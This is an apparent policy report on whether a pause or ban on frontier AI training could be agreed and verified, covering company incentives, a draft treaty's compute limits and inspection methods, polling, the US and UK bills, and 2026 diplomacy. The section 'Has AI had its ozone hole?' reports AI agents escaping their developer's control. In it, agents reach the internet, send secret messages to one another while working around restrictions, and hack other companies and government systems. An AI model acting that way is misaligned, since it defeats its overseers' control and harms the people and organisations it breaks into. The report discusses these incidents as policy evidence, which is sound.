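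Anthropic's reasons were that the capability levels were ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet some of the stricter requirements. On the last point, it cited a RAND judgement that nobody could yet protect a model's weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require government help. Semafor reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

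Companies deciding whether to pause AI development face the free-rider problem that Barrett's model describes for countries. How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones roughly indicates what a company would lose by pausing alone. If the leading closed developer stopped and everyone else continued at the same pace, a free model could match its best model in about three months. It might take longer if open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders.

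Anthropic has since argued for slowing down together, saying in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Its reason was that AI systems might soon improve themselves beyond human control. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group sceptical of a slowdown, disputes this.

On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman had just told a reporter that the industry could not "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on safety (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman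 Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that slowing down would have a downside.

None of this binds anyone, so it is not a ban or even a moratorium. Oreskovic points out that the companies had not said whether they would stop certain work or only slow it, or who would check.

### Does any company stand where DuPont stood?

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it hoped to earn more from their replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI models, in a market that is still growing fast, and they have no replacement to sell. A ban on frontier training would also leave Anthropic owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. It could use much of that computing power to run existing models for its customers, but it planned the purchases expecting to keep improving its models.

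Google is closer to DuPont in one respect, because it earns most of its income from advertising and other services. But it also sells computing power to its competitors, and Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Nvidia, whose sales depend on demand for new chips, would have even less reason to support a training ban.

The companies could still gain from a global rule that stopped all training, because each could save the heavy spending now needed to keep up and go on selling its existing models. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for computing power rented at short notice was a main cause of its third-quarter loss. But a cheap open-weight model is only a few months behind. Once the leaders stopped improving, customers would have less reason to pay twice as much for their models, and prices would probably fall. The companies would face many competitors,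 while DuPont expected few in the market for CFC substitutes.

Like DuPont, American AI companies have reason to prefer a global rule to a national one, because a Chinese developer is so close behind them. But they would not necessarily prefer a global rule to no rule, and DuPont supported one only once strict regulation at home looked likely.

Financial interests may not determine whether Anthropic accepts a costly rule. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of Anthropic's directors. This structure gives Anthropic more freedom than an ordinary company to accept such a rule, but Anthropic had the same structure when it dropped its promise to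 pause.

### Would the leaders profit from restrictions?

Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Karpf argues that the company now in the lead should not decide how fast its rivals may move, even if its concern is genuine. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, which would help whichever company was ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself.

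The suspicion of self-interest is more plausible for some rules than for others. A licence or compulsory safeguards would cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic already pays for safeguards that its competitors might then have to buy. Limits on publishing weights would remove the closed companies' cheapest competition. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI official, who called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". But a ban on all frontier training would end the product improvements that keep Anthropic ahead, so self-interest poorly explains why anyone at the company would support one.

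Customers have raised a similar objection in court. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, because subscribers would then get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

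Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. If the plaintiffs win, companies that want to slow down together will need a government to permit or require it. An AI company might then want a binding rule because antitrust law had left it no other safe way to stop racing.

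## Engineering evidence on frontier AI: whether limits could be verified

A country that stops training new AI models loses less if its rivals stop too, so it will want proof that they have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that fears superintelligence would wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty with a detailed plan for providing that proof.

### What the draft treaty would limit

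*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its central rule would cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
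| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, whereas a developer can count the training operations in advance. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which people could continue to use.

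The treaty would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a registered and monitored building. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. Governments would restrict research that makes training much cheaper, improves AI chips or undermines the inspections.

The plan starts with modest steps, in which the United States and China would renounce a few uses of AI, such as first-strike cyberattacks on each other's power grids, and begin tracking chips. Next they would exchange confidential lists of their most powerful AI systems and data centres. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test the inspections, and the treaty would follow in the fourth. In the last two stages, governments would work out how to build superintelligence safely and then build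 it.

Once the treaty applied, inspectors would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to register the smallest clusters, which suggests that the treaty's 120-day deadline for governments to register everything is optimistic.

The draft cites the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for stopping a technology early, but notes that the protocol did not ban laser testing. Its drafters want stricter limits because they think a single breach, by anyone, could be fatal.

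### How inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed possible checks and found that most needed years of research. It also found that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology.

| Method | What it detects | Available today? | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and sales records | Who owns chips, and which are missing | Partly | Days for the largest clusters, up to two years for the smallest |
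| Satellite images | Large data centres | Yes | None |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads with no known cause | Yes, where utilities cooperate | Little |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | Yes, with access | Little |
| Slow network links between chips | Prevents large training runs | Nearly | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running declared work | False declarations | No | Years |
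| Secure device added to existing chips | Forbidden use | No | Under two years to design and test |
| Protections built into new chips | Location or forbidden use | No | Two to five years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Yes | Little |

**Registries.** So few companies make advanced AI chips that inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a data centre. Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also searched for the data centres themselves, but only the largest ones, and located 15 per cent of the chips. Governments could account for more chips by demanding sales records, but those records would not cover smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues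 guess that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

A chip could also report its own location. It would exchange signals with several servers, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's statement that Nvidia privately called such tracking feasible. Nvidia's industry association had called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The American bill in question would not necessarily require tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that would let officials choose periodic audits instead, and objects that audits would be of little use unless they were unannounced.

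**Satellites and electricity.** Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large one needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That figure comes from one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

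Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility sent police the names of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, as possible cannabis growers. But this method suits a government policing its own companies, because a foreign rival would have to trust that country's meters.

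Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and seal equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because owners could legally keep running old models and inspectors would have to tell that work apart from training.

Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so slow network links between groups of chips would hinder training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets. Other methods are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in one Nvidia chip, and *Fingerprinting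 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic. If no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off, which inspectors can confirm without new technology.

**Secure hardware.** A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. Protections built into new chips might eventually let inspectors monitor them remotely. A 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that these protections would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report and thought the work would take another two to five years.

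**People.** *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at exposing secret projects. Informants may need protection and money, since several researchers knew of He Jiankui's experiment and none of them stopped it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Informants and interviews will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

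### How visible is a forbidden run?

Whether limits on frontier AI could be verified depends mostly on where governments set them. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that name a forbidden level of compute. Two put it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and the draft treaty at 10²⁴.

Parshall calculates that the highest of these, a run of 10²⁷ operations, would need about 20,000 H100 chips working constantly for two years. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, and he assumes that training achieves 40 per cent of that, so one chip would complete about 5 × 10²² operations in that time. At 1.6 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes.

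Chips, methods and budgets are now improving so fast that a training run lasting more than about four and a half months would fall behind one that started later. Longer runs would make more sense under a treaty that slowed progress, so Parshall plans for inspectors to have two years. The table applies his assumptions to the other proposed limits.

| Limit | Chips, for a run of 4½ months | Power | Chips, for a run of two years | Power |
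|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 107,000 | 170 MW | 20,000 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,070 | 1.7 MW | 200 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 107 | 0.2 MW | 20 | 0.03 MW |

Only the runs in the first row exceed 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites can reliably detect them. Newer chips can do the same work with a little over half the power, but the two-year run would still draw about 18 megawatts. At the draft treaty's limit, even the faster run would use no more power than an ordinary commercial building. A low limit leaves a wider margin before AI becomes dangerous, but inspectors would have to enforce it with registries, site visits and informants, because they could not see a breach from space.

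### Why the limit would have to keep falling

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study which estimated that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in five years what takes 243 times as much computation today.

To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to divide the limit by three every year. A limit of 10²⁷ would fall to 10²⁵ in just over four years, moving it from the first row of the table to the second, where satellites no longer help. Progress can also come in jumps. The same study attributes about two years' worth of progress to a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models.

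Koopmanschap and Barten found that as the limit falls, the search for unregistered sites fails first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips and monitoring registered ones remain fairly reliable, since inspectors deal with each chip individually.

The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as computation. In an emergency, its technical director could also lower the computation limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. Scher guesses that criminalising this research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the limit could last for decades. However, he calls the guess speculative, and AI systems may by then be doing much of the research.

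### Small experiments, scattered sites and secrets

Restrictions on research are harder to verify than limits on large training runs. A study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models found that about half of the advances took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail on a larger scale, and several of the most important advances showed their full value only in large runs. Inspectors who reviewed the code for every large registered run could spot a new method when someone tried to use it. But they would miss a method developed and used entirely on unregistered chips, and Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

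Developers can also divide one training run among many sites, each too small to stand out. But inspectors need to find only one site. Parshall considers a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread across about 130 of 235,000 possible locations in the United States. If inspections never missed a site, about 5,300 random visits over two years would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For comparison, American workplace safety officials make about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to find, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP could require more than 20,000 visits a year. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips from the factory, which works no matter how widely owners spread them.

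Inspectors who examine training code could learn trade or military secrets, and a government may refuse access for that reason alone. Slow network links avoid this problem because nobody has to read the code. Alternatively, software could examine the code and report only violations. For military sites, the draft treaty permits more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but rivals would have less access to military sites than to others, even though military sites worry them most.

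Scher also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Chip registries carry less of this risk than software that monitors what researchers do on their computers.

### When should a limit end?

The draft treaty has no end date. It suggests lifting the restrictions after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Experts would also have to agree that alignment methods work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse.

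In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks at how governments might decide when to end such an agreement. None of the earlier treaties he examined, including the Montreal Protocol and several nuclear agreements, sets out conditions that would end the whole treaty. He grades the main options for such conditions on how well they track the real danger, how easily states could confirm that they had been met, how much freedom they leave each state and whether they have worked before.

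| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to confirm | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No recent AI accidents or attacks | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A few years without incidents would be easy to confirm but weak evidence, since they would show only that AI was safe while the limit applied. Progress in safety research is a better measure of danger, but governments do not yet agree on what would count as enough.

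Finke recommends imposing the limit for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond before an outsider caught up.

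Finke's plan and the draft treaty differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, a state that wanted to resume training could refuse to extend the limit and wait for it to expire. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China must both agree to change the rules, so either could keep the limit in place indefinitely. A state could still leave, but only after a year's notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Bearce and colleagues' finding on end dates suggests that governments would accept a five-year limit sooner, but the draft treaty gives better protection if the safety problems take decades to solve.

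### How much verification is enough?

The bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions had no inspectors, but a limit on frontier AI would need them if it required rival powers to give up something they valued and could partly hide.

Parshall uses a rule from the theory of inspections. A rational government cheats if its chance of being caught is below *gain ÷ (gain + penalty)*, where the gain is what it wins by getting away with it. Inspectors therefore need a better than even chance of catching it if gain and penalty are equal, and a chance above 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the penalty. For blinding lasers the gain was tiny, so even a slight risk of exposure could deter cheating. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might risk almost any penalty.

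But the gain from a secret run also depends on its size. With today's training methods, a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably produce nothing better than models anyone can already download, since developers used more computation than that for many of them, so missing such a run would matter little at first. Much larger runs are the most likely to produce something new, and they are also the easiest to find. For the first few years, existing verification methods could therefore probably support a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP, if the United States and China admitted each other's inspectors. As algorithms improved, smaller runs would become worth hiding, and the outcome would depend on the research restrictions, the part inspectors are least able to check.

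Whether a government would cheat also depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. A government convinced that nobody could control superintelligence would see no benefit in building it in secret. Scher and colleagues expect states to sign only once their leaders are very worried, which would make cheating less tempting. But leaders can change, and some may trust their own scientists to succeed where others would fail, so inspections have to be good enough to deter the least worried member.

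Governments could begin with inspectors, cameras and idle chips, or wait for hardware that allows less intrusive checks. But secure chips might take two to five years. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, the computation needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 9 to 243 in that time, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller training runs.

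## Political evidence on frontier AI: public concern, bills and diplomacy

Inspectors could check a limit on frontier training only after the United States and China had agreed to one. Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, but the US president told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

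### Support for slowing down

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of American adults thought artificial intelligence was developing too fast, while 27 per cent found the pace about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, although fear of losing to China is President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

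Two earlier polls, both commissioned by campaign groups, asked about prohibition itself. In January 2025 YouGov questioned about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants superintelligence banned. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults.

| Poll | Country | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
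| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | Britain | Outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | United States | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said never, or only once it is proved safe |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | United States | How fast is AI developing? | 64% said too fast |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | United States | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% said extremely or very |

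The institute's 64 per cent includes both people who never want superhuman AI and people who would accept it once it is proven safe, so it measures support for a moratorium better than support for a permanent ban. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

People also have different reasons for wanting a slowdown. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under control. A ban on superintelligence would do little to help a truck driver who expects to lose work to a far less capable system.

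### How much voters care

Respondents can call any number of things very important, so the AP-NORC result is better evidence of agreement than of priority. When pollsters compared issues before the November midterm elections, AI was not near the top. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters were most concerned about the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) also found the economy in first place. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

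EconoTimes also cites a poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium on AI data centres (Bloomberg Government, *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez*, 2026). A moratorium would restrict the computing power available for training without requiring anyone to define superintelligence. But companies could build elsewhere, and voters who dislike a data centre nearby may not mind one abroad.

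Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. Two thirds of Americans disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, but few think either party would handle it better.

### Appeals from outside government

In September 2025, as leaders gathered at the UN, more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce those limits, but left governments to choose them. With less than a month left, governments have not begun negotiating such an agreement.

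The Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement that October. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

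The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called for a treaty in June 2026. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun objected. He had argued for years that it was too early to worry about machines taking over when nobody could build one that learned as well as a cat. If superintelligence is that far off, banning it would sacrifice little for now, but the limits on research needed to enforce the ban could still do considerable harm.

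### The American and British bills

Legislators in both countries proposed outright bans in September 2026. In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September and summarised it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that ControlAI had drafted. The table's description of the British bill is based on ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from the version Sobel introduced.

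| | American bill | British bill (campaign's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services |
| Other restrictions | A pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department has set rules | A ban on automating AI research, and limits on improving skills such as hacking and manipulation |
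| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Foreign policy | Seek international agreements and use export controls | Make demonstrable progress towards an international ban |

The American definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one, because an AI system would only have to match people to meet it. Today's best models already do many kinds of mental work as well as people, so a court might decide that the ban covers products already on sale. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans and helping to design biological weapons, so companies could lose existing products as well as future ones.

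ControlAI's definition avoids measuring intelligence, but nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the armed forces, so the draft relies on restricting steps that might lead to such a system. Deliberately making a model much better at breaking into computers without human direction could count as helping to develop superintelligence. The draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence, so this could apply even to a developer who meant to find and repair weaknesses. The ban on automating AI research would also burden developers, who already use their models to speed up that work.

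Neither bill is likely to pass. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the American bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would do much less. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

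Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Their objection is another example of the free-rider problem. The sponsors propose to pause first and seek agreements afterwards, but a country that has already paused has less to offer its rivals in return for pausing too.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Sobel's was due for its second reading on 13 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first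 Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which suggests that MPs never debated the bill itself.

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* claims the support of more than 125 British lawmakers, fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. Sobel says they support binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which need not mean a ban. The government may accept something narrower. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it is exploring measures aimed at national security risks. Sobel has also proposed letting ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Governments usually accept an emergency power more easily than a ban, because they give up nothing until they use the power.

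### Speeches, summits and promises

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes how AI dominated the opening week of the General Assembly. On Monday 21 September, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland urged stronger controls. Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

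President Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026) reports that the United States then announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement on military decisions.

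On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera (2026).

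| Event in 2026 | Result | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by 22 countries, 21 September | A shared principle of human control | No treaty |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September | Further talks and an incident channel | No treaty |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Promises on testing and warnings, with no deadlines or common risk limits | No |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November | Spoken support for "guardrails" and human control | No treaty |
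| Guterres's request, 23 November | A proposed one-year timetable | No |

None of these prohibits building anything. The talks between the United States and China are still the most important of the five, because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. An incident channel could also give each government practice in reporting accidents to the other, which any treaty that relied on reporting would require.

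### Has AI had its ozone hole?

News of the ozone hole came 19 months before the final CFC talks opened. The nearest equivalent in AI is a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own in July and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages while working around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their systems had hacked into other companies. Davies reports that AI agents also breached government systems in Australia and the United States.

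Some of these events quickly reached the UN. A UN-backed scientific panel warned in September that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Two days later, Hugging Face's chief executive briefed the Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei.

There is less evidence that the incidents changed what any major government was willing to do. Burnham said Britain was "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation, but his government opposed Sobel's bill after the incidents. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree on how strict the rules should be and which risks they should address.

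The American position moved a little further. Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN, but within days his government agreed to talks with China, and by November he was talking about guardrails. The incidents may have contributed, though both leaders had other reasons to ease tensions over AI. Trump paid close attention to superintelligence, but he saw it mainly as a prize and kept describing AI as a race that the United States had to win.

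China's public position seems to have changed little. According to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI would "always remain under human control", and a foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering". In its account of the Shenzhen talks, China repeated Xi's earlier words about human control almost exactly.

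It is too early to conclude that the AI incidents have failed to prompt talks. If talks took as long to start as they did after the discovery of the ozone hole, counting from July 2026, they would begin in February 2028. But the ozone hole had two advantages as a trigger. Any country with the right instruments could measure it, whereas much of what outsiders know about the AI incidents comes from the companies involved. The remedy was also fairly clear, because scientists already suspected CFCs. By contrast, a government alarmed by AI agents that break into computers could improve its computer security, punish the developer or require better containment, without banning anything.

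### Is a disaster necessary?

The earlier cases can be read as showing that governments give up a valuable technology only after visible harm. CFC regulation stalled when the science became less alarming, and the cluster munitions talks began after a war had left unexploded bomblets across Lebanon. By this reasoning, a few computer break-ins will not persuade governments to give up a technology on which companies have staked hundreds of billions of dollars.

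Campaigners reply that superintelligence might leave no chance to learn from a disaster. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Sobel likewise warns that "we may not get many more". This risk is a good reason for governments to act early, but not evidence that they will.

Governments banned blinding lasers and human cloning because of warnings, when there were almost no victims. Campaigners for AI bans can cite these as precedents, but hardly anyone needed either technology. Warnings might be enough for a narrow ban on AI uses that governments do not want, such as help with making biological weapons. They are less likely to be enough for a ban on superintelligence while the American president thinks that whoever builds it first will win.

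The ozone hole suggests a third possibility. Governments acted without waiting for a count of deaths, because the measurement made a forecast believable and scientists from many countries could examine the evidence. An AI equivalent might be a dangerous ability that independent experts in both the United States and China could reproduce under safe conditions. Such a demonstration would be more persuasive than a company's account of its own accident, though each government might also learn from it how to build the dangerous system.

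A disaster might not produce a useful ban either. Sanders has compared the danger to Chernobyl, but the conventions governments adopted after that accident did nothing to prevent another. After an AI disaster, frightened governments might also decide they needed more powerful AI of their own for protection.

### A treaty without the United States or China

Supporters of Sobel's bill want Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". The G20, a group of large economies, is a poor place to adopt a ban because it works by consensus, its communiqués are not treaties, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. Britain could use the meetings to recruit partners and then negotiate elsewhere, as Norway did on cluster munitions.

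The 22 countries behind the September declaration could probably write a treaty quickly, because they already agree on the principle. Most of them would give up very little, since few have a company anywhere near the frontier. But without the two countries that produce most frontier models, the treaty would not stop the training it was meant to prevent. It would resemble the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

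A treaty among willing countries could still affect outsiders in three ways:

- **Markets.** Aguirre wants countries to exclude AI companies that fail basic safety requirements. A bloc with enough customers could make that expensive for a company, but its own firms would lose access to the best models.
- **Equipment.** The Netherlands could restrict sales of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan could restrict the chips themselves. Both depend heavily on American goodwill, so they would be risking retaliation from a much stronger partner.
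- **Location.** Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law could reach part of a leading developer directly. Google could move the work to California.

Each method would raise the cost of building superintelligence without preventing it. Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping point applies here because penalties change an outsider's choice only if enough countries impose them, and American and Chinese companies could survive on their large home markets for some time.

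Such a treaty would probably be most useful after Trump's term ends in January 2029, when a successor who wanted limits could join an existing agreement instead of starting from nothing. To prepare for that, the negotiators would have to write rules that both an American president and a Chinese leader could accept, including inspections that would hardly be necessary in a treaty among countries with no frontier laboratories.
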